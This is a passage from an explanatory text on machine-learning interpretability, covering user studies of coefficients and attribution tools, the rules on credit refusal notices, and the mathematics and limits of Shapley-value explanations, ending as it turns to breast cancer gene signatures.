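The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, changed the order of events. People valued all 12 apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw the model and revised their estimates. This let the researchers measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the model's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

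This measure equals 1 for someone who adopts the model's figure and 0.5 for someone who settles halfway between that figure and their own. It didn't differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment as well as everyone else did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is information overload, in which a screen full of numbers draws attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, people had studied each apartment before any coefficients appeared. The second reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. Those who knew the two-feature formula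 had guessed well, so their anchor was close to the inflated price, while the others apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout and guessed lower. In the third experiment, participants saw their own first estimate instead.

A fourth experiment with 800 people separated these two explanations. The researchers used only the two-feature model and removed that anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. Half the participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. Without the message, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million with visible coefficients and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With the message, it was $1.27 million in both groups. The researchers also invented a stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square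 feet, for which the model predicted a price of about $1.1 million. For this apartment, the message reduced the gap between the visible and hidden groups from $110,000 to $50,000, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

The effect survived without the guessing step, so that anchor can't be the whole explanation. Overload fits the results, but participants may instead have noticed the third bathroom, looked up its price in the formula and accepted $350,000 as the going rate. A small pilot study gives some support to the second explanation. People who had used the visible two-feature model gave first estimates for new apartments that were closer to the model's predictions, which they hadn't yet seen. The researchers suspect that they had absorbed the coefficients. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because a message telling people to allow for an odd layout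 would help in either case, and the experiments didn't record where people looked or how they reasoned.

There is less evidence that people consciously trusted the visible model more. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in the visible two-feature model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than in the hidden eight-feature model. In the second, there was no significant difference.

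Despite these results, coefficients can still help people find faults. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had time to look for weaknesses in the model as a whole, while the participants had to value one apartment after another and weren't told to audit anything. Hospitals and banks need to check both the whole model and its individual predictions, and a display that helps an auditor may hinder the person who handles individual cases.

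All the participants were laypeople, and the evidence on mistakes comes from one type of model and three unusual apartments. The eight-feature version had a negative coefficient for total rooms because that count overlaps with the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have mistaken this for an error. If so, part of the trouble with the eight-feature model came from the reversed sign, and not from the number of features alone.

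### Looking for faults with attribution tools

Auditors usually have more to work with than a list of coefficients. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether attribution scores help people choose the better of two models. The 796 participants, also recruited online, saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, then chose the one they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The Los Angeles model had done better on held-out listings from its own city, but it did worse on the New York listings used for the test.

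Each explanation was a bar chart of the most important features. Some participants saw scores from SHAP, an attribution tool based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. Others saw coefficients from either a ridge or a lasso model, two kinds of linear model that shrink coefficients to avoid fitting noise. A control group saw random numbers in the same format. The researchers ran the test with 19 numerical features and again with eight more, most of them yes-or-no categories.

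| Explanation | Correct with 19 features | Correct with 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP scores | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 features, people shown SHAP values answered correctly 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for the placebo group, who saw random numbers. SHAP's gain over the placebo is therefore about nine points, although its gain over guessing is almost 20. With 19 features, the gain over the placebo is about three points. Ridge coefficients did worse than random numbers with 27 features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who learned nothing from the bars chose the model with the smaller error on the displayed listing. That strategy gives the right answer in five of ten cases with 19 features and six of ten with 27, close to the placebo results.

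The charts showed between one and 19 features, and this number had no detectable effect on people's success. This is compatible with the apartment experiments, where two coefficients were much easier to use than eight, because those participants had to predict what the model would do, while Dinu and colleagues asked which model was better. Someone can follow a short formula without knowing whether it will work in another city.

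In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 professional data scientists each a model that predicted from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used the explainable boosting machine and its graphs, and five used SHAP with a different model of similar accuracy. All received a tutorial. The task included common problems that other data scientists had described to the researchers in interviews about their work.

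| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| 1994 data that may no longer apply | 10 of 11 |
| Clues to the model's errors in 20 misclassified cases | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| Two features recording the same education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary grouping of working hours | 3 of 11 |
| One employer type entered under three names | 1 of 11 |

The missing ages resemble the pneumonia data, where staff had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero. Kaur and colleagues replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predicted chance of a high income jumped at exactly 38. They asked participants about the relationship between age and income, which gave everyone a reason to look at the graph for age. Seven of the 11 participants still didn't identify the problem. The high score for old data is less impressive because the researchers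 asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today.

Four successes among only 11 people are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 11 and 69 per cent, so Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed. Respondents leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or seen manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced respondents were less inclined to deploy it. Some participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced graphs. Caruana, whose additive models were among the tools tested, is a co-author of the study, so its criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the method.

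### Faults nobody has been told to look for

The census questions pointed people to the right feature, but in practice a reviewer often doesn't know what kind of fault to expect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with image models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The researchers planted three: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to use the tag instead of the bones.

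They confirmed that a model relied on a signal by adding the signal to images the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85 per cent of those images moved to the class linked with the signal, and as normal if the share was below 10 per cent for every signal and class.

In the user study, 200 people judged models that identify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some had been told about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One type of explanation was an attribution map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. Another was a concept test, in which the user names a concept such as stripes and the method measures how much the model depends on it. A third listed the training images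 that most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who hadn't been told about the signals, because none of those groups clearly rejected the faulty model. That is a demanding standard. Uninformed people with attribution maps or concept tests rated the faulty model a point below the normal one, while people without explanations rated the two equally. But the faulty model's rating was still 3, the middle of the scale, which wouldn't stop anyone from deploying it. Only people who knew about the signals and had the concept test rated it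 below 3, and that test works only if someone thinks of the right concept to try.

Attribution maps also raised false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score on which 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate resemblance. On hand X-rays with a tag, maps from the faulty model scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method, and maps from the normal model scored between 0.46 and 0.61, even though that model ignored the tag. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that the normal model was faulty.

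The evidence from X-rays without tags is less clear. For three of the four attribution methods, the maps of the faulty and normal models resembled each other only weakly, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues treat this as a sign that the maps do not help detect an unknown signal, but it could also mean that the maps do reveal a difference between the models. To use that difference, a reviewer would need a normal model for comparison and some way to tell which differences matter. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to score how well explanation methods detect unknown signals, and argues that some of the methods may be effective.

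### From eight features to thousands

None of these studies asked people to read thousands of named features. An image has thousands of pixels, but a person sees them as one picture. The models in the apartment experiments had at most eight coefficients, so applying the results to a model with 10,000 is an extrapolation.

Extrapolating from these experiments to models with very many features is safest for how well people can predict what a model will do. Going from two visible coefficients to eight roughly doubled people's error, and 10,000 would be far harder still. The extrapolation is weaker for catching mistakes, because people in the first experiment corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment about equally well with two features and with eight. Readers faced with 10,000 coefficients might simply stop reading them. The coefficients would then do little to distract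 them from the case, but wouldn't help them find faults either. People might still trust the model more because a full list exists, just as some of the data scientists trusted their tools because they had graphs.

Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the faults they had planted with a test that works for any number of inputs. Anyone who suspects a model relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to some images and count how many predictions change, without reading the model or an explanation of it. Asking people for their own estimate before they see the model should also work for models with many inputs, provided people can judge a case from the few features they know.

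The warning message would be harder to adapt. In the apartment experiment, the researchers knew which two features formed the odd combination and wrote the message by hand. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. But if each of the roughly 50 million pairs in a 10,000-feature model had a one-in-a-million chance of looking odd in a given case, the average case would contain 50 odd pairs, and the warning would appear almost every time. A useful warning would have to flag only the combinations that change the prediction.

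## Explaining credit refusals with Shapley values

American lenders must explain individual predictions to the people affected, however many features their models use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, a federal rule, implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must come with specific reasons, or with notice of the right to request them within 60 days. Citing internal policy or a score below the pass mark isn't enough.

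Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The lender must name the true reason even when its link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

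This part of the law requires lenders to explain a model's decisions faithfully, but it doesn't require the model to be sound. A lender whose model marks people down for the age of their cars can comply by giving the car's age as a reason. The notice doesn't have to say whether an older car raises or lowers the score, so the applicant can't check the sign of the effect as the estate agent did.

The CFPB once explained how the duty applies to AI in two circulars, 2022-03 and 2023-03. Circular 2022-03, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Krieg DeVault, said that a lender could not excuse a missing explanation by claiming that its technology was too opaque to understand. Circular 2023-03, reprinted by Compliance Alliance, told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the official sample forms if the listed reasons weren't the true ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau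 withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau withdrew 67 documents that day because it no longer wanted to issue guidance, and did not dispute their content.

A lender that uses a neural network must still give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed other parts of the regulation from 21 July 2026, covering disparate impact (neutral practices that hurt a protected group more), discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes.

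### What supervisors and the European Union ask for

Bank supervisors are concerned with whether a model is sound. From 2011, their main guidance was a letter known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced on 17 April 2026. The new guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), divides validation into conceptual soundness (a model's design, assumptions and data), outcomes analysis (comparing predictions with what happened) and continued monitoring. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as more practical evidence of conceptual soundness. A bank could therefore offer attribution scores as part of its case that a model is sound.

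The new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. It states that it isn't enforceable and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI. The document also rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and announces a request for information on banks' use of AI.

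The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting financial fraud, as the industry federation Leaseurope explains. The duties for these high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days earlier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

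Article 86 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Its starting date is open to argument because *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* postpones the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on those definitions. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

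### Dividing a prediction among its features

Notices of refusal and supervisors' reviews both require a way to divide a prediction among features. An additive model already does this, but in other models the effect of one feature depends on the rest. The Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, divides these joint effects among the features. It was designed for games in which players form coalitions and each coalition earns a payoff. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) describes how SHAP applies it to models by treating the features as the players.

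A value function *v* gives the payoff of every subset *S* of features. The payoff is the model's average prediction given only the applicant's values for the features in *S*, minus its average prediction given none of them. Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent risk of default on average and 30 per cent for an applicant with missed payments, high card balances and a short time in her job. The value function divides the difference of 20 percentage points as follows.

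| Features known | *v*, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Missed payments | 8 |
| Card balances | 4 |
| Time in job | 2 |
| Missed payments and card balances | 18 |
| Missed payments and time in job | 10 |
| Card balances and time in job | 6 |
| All three | 20 |

Missed payments add 8 points if they are counted first but 14 if card balances are counted before them, because the model adds more points for the combination than the total it would add for each alone. Neither figure is a more correct measure of the contribution of missed payments.

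Shapley resolved this by stating four conditions that a fair division should meet. The scores must add up to the total (efficiency). Features that contribute identically must get equal scores (symmetry), and a feature that never contributes must get zero (the dummy condition). If a game is the sum of two others, each feature's score must be the sum of its scores in those two (additivity).

Only one set of values meets these conditions. The table above is the sum of four small games, each of which has a fixed value when all its members are present and zero otherwise. The values are 8 for missed payments alone, 4 for card balances alone, 2 for time in job alone, and an extra 6 for missed payments and card balances together. In each small game, symmetry and efficiency divide the value equally among the members, and the dummy condition gives every other feature zero, so the 6 splits into 3 and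 3. Additivity then gives 8 + 3 = 11 for missed payments, 4 + 3 = 7 for card balances and 2 for time in job. Every value function splits into such games in exactly one way, so the same argument works for any number of features.

Another way to get these scores is to add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one adds.

| Order | Missed payments | Card balances | Time in job |
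|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, balances, job | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Payments, job, balances | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Balances, payments, job | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Balances, job, payments | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Job, payments, balances | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Job, balances, payments | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 11 | 7 | 2 |

Many orders share the same set of earlier features, and collecting them gives the usual formula for the score of feature *i* among *p* features:

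φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)], summed over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*.

Here |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

### Avoiding the full list of subsets

Three features have 2³ = 8 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer could evaluate the formula directly for a model with 300 features.

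One solution is to draw orders at random, record what each feature adds, and average the results. Missed payments add 8 points in half of all orders and 14 in the other half, so the standard deviation is 3. The average of 100 random orders therefore has a standard error of 0.3 points, and 10,000 orders reduce it to 0.03. With 300 features, each order needs 301 values of *v*, and each value is an average over many predictions.

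Such errors are small compared with a score of 11, but they can change a notice of refusal. If an applicant's fourth and fifth reasons differ by only 0.1 points, an estimate from 100 orders will often rank them wrongly, so the random draw will decide which one she sees. The related method KernelSHAP samples subsets instead of orders and fits a weighted linear regression to the subsets' values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that KernelSHAP estimates the same quantity that the exact formula computes.

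Models built from decision trees allow an exact shortcut. Take one tree, the applicant, and one other person for comparison. For each subset *S*, imagine a hybrid who has the applicant's values for the features in *S* and the other person's values for the rest. The hybrid ends up at a particular leaf, or end point, of the tree only by passing every test on the way there. Suppose that the applicant's values pass and the other person's fail for *a* of the features on that path, and that the reverse holds for *b* of them. The hybrid then reaches the leaf only if *S* contains all *a* features of the first kind and none of the *b* features of the second. (If both people fail on some feature, no hybrid gets there.)

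We now add features in a random order. A feature of the first kind brings the hybrid to the leaf only if it comes after the others of its kind and before all those of the second kind, which has probability (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)!. The feature's score from this leaf is that probability times the leaf's value. A feature of the second kind takes the hybrid away from the leaf with probability *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)!, so its score is minus that probability times the leaf's value.

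Because Shapley values are additive, the program can add up these scores over all leaves and trees, then average over the people used for comparison. A model with 500 trees of 64 leaves each, compared with 100 people, needs 3.2 million such calculations. A computer can do these easily, and the number of subsets no longer matters.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

The example took the value function as given, but someone has to decide what the model should predict when it lacks some features, since most models need a value for every input. Sarpong and Commey call this choice often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods. Apart from subtracting the average prediction, the two main options are

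marginal: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x_S*, *X*_rest)]

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X_S* = *x_S*]

where *f* is the model, *x_S* is the applicant's values for the features in *S*, and *X* is a random past applicant. The marginal version fills the gaps with values from any past applicant, which breaks the correlation between the known features and the missing ones. The conditional version uses only past applicants who match on the known features, which keeps the correlation. The two agree when all features are independent.

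Two identical inputs show the difference most clearly. Suppose two columns always hold the same number, with an average of 0, and the model returns the first column (*f* = *x*₁). For an applicant with the value 1 in both columns, the prediction is 1, so the scores must add up to 1.

| Features known | Marginal *v* | Conditional *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
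| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal version, the program fills the first column with random values that average 0, even when it knows the second column. The first column therefore adds 1 in either order, and the scores are (1, 0). Under the conditional version, knowing that the second column is 1 reveals that the first is 1 too. Whichever column comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

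The marginal scores describe which inputs the model's calculation uses. The conditional scores describe how much an observer can learn about the prediction from each input, whether or not the model uses it. This difference matters even when the inputs aren't identical. If they are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional scores are 0.55 for the input the model uses and 0.45 for the one it ignores.

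The marginal version fits the law better for a notice of refusal. Regulation B's commentary limits the reasons to factors that the lender actually scored, and conditional scores could lead the lender to cite a factor that the model doesn't use. But a lender might want conditional scores to check for discrimination. If the second column were a protected characteristic that the lender had withheld from the model, a score of 0.5 would be a sign that the predictions still follow it closely.

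A drawback of the marginal version is that it evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. To find the value of the first column alone, the program runs the model on inputs where the two columns differ, although they never do in the data. Suppose the model is *f* = 10*x*₁ − 9*x*₂. It makes the same predictions as *f* = *x*₁ for every real applicant, but its marginal scores are 10 and −9, while its conditional scores are still 0.5 each. An analyst who wants to know what the formula contains should see the marginal scores, but they would bewilder an applicant, because they describe two large effects that always nearly cancel.

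The conditional version is also harder to compute. A lender with a million past applicants may have none who match a new applicant on 150 features, so it needs other models to estimate the missing values. Any mistakes in those models become part of the explanation.

### The comparison group can change the main reason

A feature's Shapley value also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. In an additive scorecard, a feature's marginal Shapley value is the applicant's points for it minus the average points in the comparison group. This is very close to the two methods that Regulation B's commentary gives as examples. One finds the features on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. The other uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

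The two can give different reasons. In this invented scorecard, the pass mark is 200 and the applicant has 180 points.

| Feature | Applicant | All applicants | Just passed | Gap to all | Gap to just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 80 | 53 | 30 | 3 |
| Card balances | 40 | 60 | 52 | 20 | 12 |
| Time in job | 30 | 40 | 38 | 10 | 8 |
| Income | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 180 | 240 | 203 | 60 | 23 |

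Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant's main problem is her payment history. Applicants who only just pass also have poor payment histories, so compared with them her main problem is her card balances. Both comparisons describe the scorecard correctly, and the commentary accepts both. The first explains why she is riskier than average, but the second is probably more useful to someone who wants to know how she fell short.

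Four reasons can explain much of the gap in a score from this scorecard, but not from a model with hundreds of features. If a gap of 60 points came equally from 300 features, any four would account for only 0.8 points. Real gaps are rarely spread so evenly, but overlapping features can split up a single reason, as they did with the clotting-time problem in Münster. Suppose five features count missed payments over different periods, each with a gap of 6 points, and four unrelated features have gaps of 7 to 10. The unrelated features would fill all four places on the notice, and missed payments, with a combined gap of 30, would not appear. The lender would then have omitted a principal reason, which the commentary forbids.

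Adding the five scores before ranking them solves this in an additive model. When features interact, the sum can depend on whether the lender treats them as separate players or as one. Suppose three features add 6 points only in combination. Each gets 2 as a separate player, so two of them have a combined score of 4. If the lender treats those two as a single player, the pair gets 3.

### When opposite models have the same scores

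An applicant who reads that a feature raised her predicted risk will want to know whether changing it would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably show whether it would.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline, which is a comparison group or a single reference case. This is Shapley's efficiency condition. A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method often used for neural networks.

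The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary in a small interval around the applicant's value and that some of the baseline lies outside that interval. The second is that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and almost any way further off. Common neural networks are this flexible because they can represent any function made of straight pieces, but linear models aren't, since their slope is the same everywhere. In a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so anyone who knows that difference can recover the coefficient from the score.

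For example, the applicant's car might be five years old, while half the cars in the comparison group are one year old and the other half are eight. Two invented models predict her risk of default from the car's age alone.

| Age of car | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 8% |
| 4 years | 22% | 18% |
| 5 years (the applicant) | 20% | 20% |
| 6 years | 18% | 22% |
| 8 years | 2% | 24% |

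Both models predict 20 per cent for her and an average of 16 per cent for the comparison group. Because there is only one feature, completeness means its score must be 20 − 16 = 4 percentage points in both models. Yet a newer car would raise her risk under model A and lower it under model B.

An analyst can't tell the two models apart from the score. Suppose she sees a score of 4 and concludes with probability *h* that risk rises with the car's age. She is right about model B with probability *h* and right about model A with probability 1 − *h*. These add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the score and tossed a coin, fair or biased. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of flexible models exist for any score and any number of features. An analyst who wants a guarantee for every possible model therefore can't do better than guessing. The same is true when she wants to know whether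 a feature has any effect near the applicant, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the feature has no effect there.

People draw this kind of conclusion in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that the rules had no effect on the survival results.

They recommend that analysts define the question precisely and then test it directly on the model. To find out whether a newer car would help, the lender can change the car's age from five to four, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. With 300 features and two alternative values for each, testing single changes takes 600 predictions. Pairs of changes take 179,400 and triples take about 36 million, so a full search soon requires a lot of computation, although most applicants can change only a few features. The results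 also describe only the model. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed may produce an applicant who couldn't exist, and even a realistic change may not make anyone more likely to repay.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both for a range of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Supporters of Shapley values can therefore only partly defend them by pointing out that a lender's model is unlikely to be as bad as the worst case. A lender can avoid the problem for missed payments by forcing the model's predicted risk to rise with them, but it then knows the direction from the model's design and doesn't need the score to find it.

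A better defence is that a Shapley value is meant to divide up the difference between one prediction and an average, not to predict the effect of a change. Regulation B requires something similar, since lenders must state the factors that counted against the applicant but needn't give their direction or advise the applicant on what to do. On this view, the theorem rules out using Shapley values for the advice that applicants are likely to read into a notice of refusal, but not for the notice itself. A lender that wants to give such advice should test the changes separately.

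### Why attribution tools disagree

Different attribution tools often give different scores for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two tools ranked the features identically, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. With agreement this low, two lenders using the same model but different tools could easily send the same applicant different reasons.

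Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to five choices that users rarely see.

| Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent |
| Reference | What the method compares the case with |
| Path | How the method moves from the reference to the case |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered cases count as near the original |
| Conservation rule | What quantity the method passes back through a network's layers |

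The first two matter most for Shapley values, as the identical columns and the scorecard showed. The third matters for Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from the reference to the case and adds up the model's slope for each feature along the way. For example, if the model is *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂², the reference is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 1), neither feature has any effect while the other is 0, so their Shapley values are both ½. Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to the first and 2/3 to the second, because the second is squared. Both methods are complete and linear, and both calculations are correct and use the same reference.

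Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct usually makes little sense, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. In support, they cite the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, but SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's conditions. The theorem actually shows that scores from methods that satisfy them can still fail to reveal how a model behaves. Whether methods can disagree is a separate question, and the example above shows that they can.

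Their conclusion is also too permissive for lending, where the purpose of the explanation limits the choices. A lender has to name factors it actually scored, which favours the marginal value function, and the commentary describes two acceptable comparison groups. A tool that makes other choices may produce a reasonable explanation, but not the one the applicant is entitled to.

The uniqueness of the Shapley value, which Biccari and colleagues regard as SHAP's main attraction, doesn't remove these choices. The four conditions produce a single set of scores only after someone has chosen a value function. They don't determine whether the identical columns should get (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), because each pair satisfies all four conditions in its own game.

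### From single refusals to a ranking of features

A supervisor who asks about conceptual soundness is asking about the whole model, not one applicant. The usual method is to compute Shapley values for many applicants and average their absolute values for each feature, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. The Münster team's program ranked terms this way. The ranking doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output, so a reviewer can't use it to check that each effect has the expected sign.

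As in the hospital models, such an average can rank a feature low when it matters greatly to only a few people. If a lender refuses 5 per cent of applicants, a feature that drives the refusals may rank below one that moves everyone's score slightly. A supervisor interested in refusals should ask for a ranking based only on the refused applicants, which takes no extra computation.

A zero in the ranking can also mislead. Suppose a model uses two records of missed payments, the lender's own and a credit bureau's. The two records always agree in the data, and half of all applicants have missed payments.

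| Lender's record | Bureau's record | Predicted risk | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Missed payments | 30% | Half |
| None | None | 10% | Half |
| Missed payments | None | 50% | None |
| None | Missed payments | 70% | None |

The last two predictions are strange, but nothing in the training data would have corrected them, since no applicant has those combinations. The average prediction is 20 per cent. For an applicant with missed payments, the marginal value of the lender's record alone is (30 + 50)/2 − 20 = 20. The value of the bureau's record alone is (30 + 70)/2 − 20 = 30, and the value of both together is 30 − 20 = 10. The lender's record therefore adds 20 if it comes first and 10 − 30 = −20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. The same calculation gives 0 for applicants without missed payments.

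The lender's record therefore scores zero for every applicant and ranks last. An analyst who concluded from this that the model didn't need the record might save effort by setting it to "none" for everyone. The predicted risk for applicants with missed payments would then rise from 30 to 70 per cent. Averaging over more applicants wouldn't reveal the danger, because every individual score is zero. It is safer to refit the model without the feature and compare the two versions on held-out applicants. Here the new model would learn from the bureau's record alone and predict 30 and 10 per cent, as before.

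## Breast cancer gene signatures: different lists that predict equally well

The two records of missed payments could replace each other because they always agreed. Gene data contain thousands of features that can partly replace each other, and researchers have argued for two decades about what this means for a test sold as MammaPrint. It uses the activity of 70 genes to estimate whether a breast tumour will metastasise (spread to distant organs). Doctors wanted such a test because they were giving chemotherapy to many women who would have survived without it.

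### Choosing 70 genes from 25,000

In 2002, Laura van 't Veer and colleagues measured the expression (activity) of about 25,000 genes in breast tumours. They chose the genes for their score using data from 78 patients under 55 whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. According to *Systematic Pathway Enrichment Analysis of a Genome-Wide Association Study on Breast Cancer*, 34 of these 78 patients developed metastases within five years.

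*Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) describes how the team selected the genes. The team first dropped genes whose expression barely varied between tumours, which left about 5,000. They ranked these by how strongly each gene's expression correlated with the patients' outcomes, and built the score from the top 70. They then tested the score on 19 other patients, and a later study found that it also predicted survival in a group of 295.

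With 5,000 genes and only 78 patients, some genes will correlate strongly with the outcome by chance. A gene unrelated to the outcome has a correlation beyond ±0.3 in about 0.8 per cent of samples this size, so about 38 of 5,000 such genes would exceed that threshold. The team's longer list had 231 genes, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so most of them probably reflected real associations.

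Weitzman (2002), in *Breast cancer prognosis*, reported that patients with the "poor prognosis" pattern had a 28-fold higher chance of metastases within five years than patients with the "good prognosis" pattern. The 28 is a ratio of odds, not of chances, so it would fit risks of 84 and 16 per cent. *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics* gives a more modest picture of the signature, with an AUC of about 0.7.

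Researchers soon interpreted the list biologically. Weitzman noted that it included genes for invasion, metastasis and the growth of blood vessels. *Breast Cancer Resistance Likelihood and Personalized Treatment Through Integrated Multiomics* sorts all 70 genes by function, with 15 for disturbed cell division, 12 for blood vessels, 11 for proliferation and the change to cancerous growth, eight for invasion and metastasis, six for growth signals and two for resistance to cell death. The remaining 16 have other or unknown functions. So 54 of the 70 genes have a plausible role in cancer, although gene function played no part in the ranking. This is evidence that the score is sound only if a list with no special importance would look less convincing.

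### Seven other lists from the same patients

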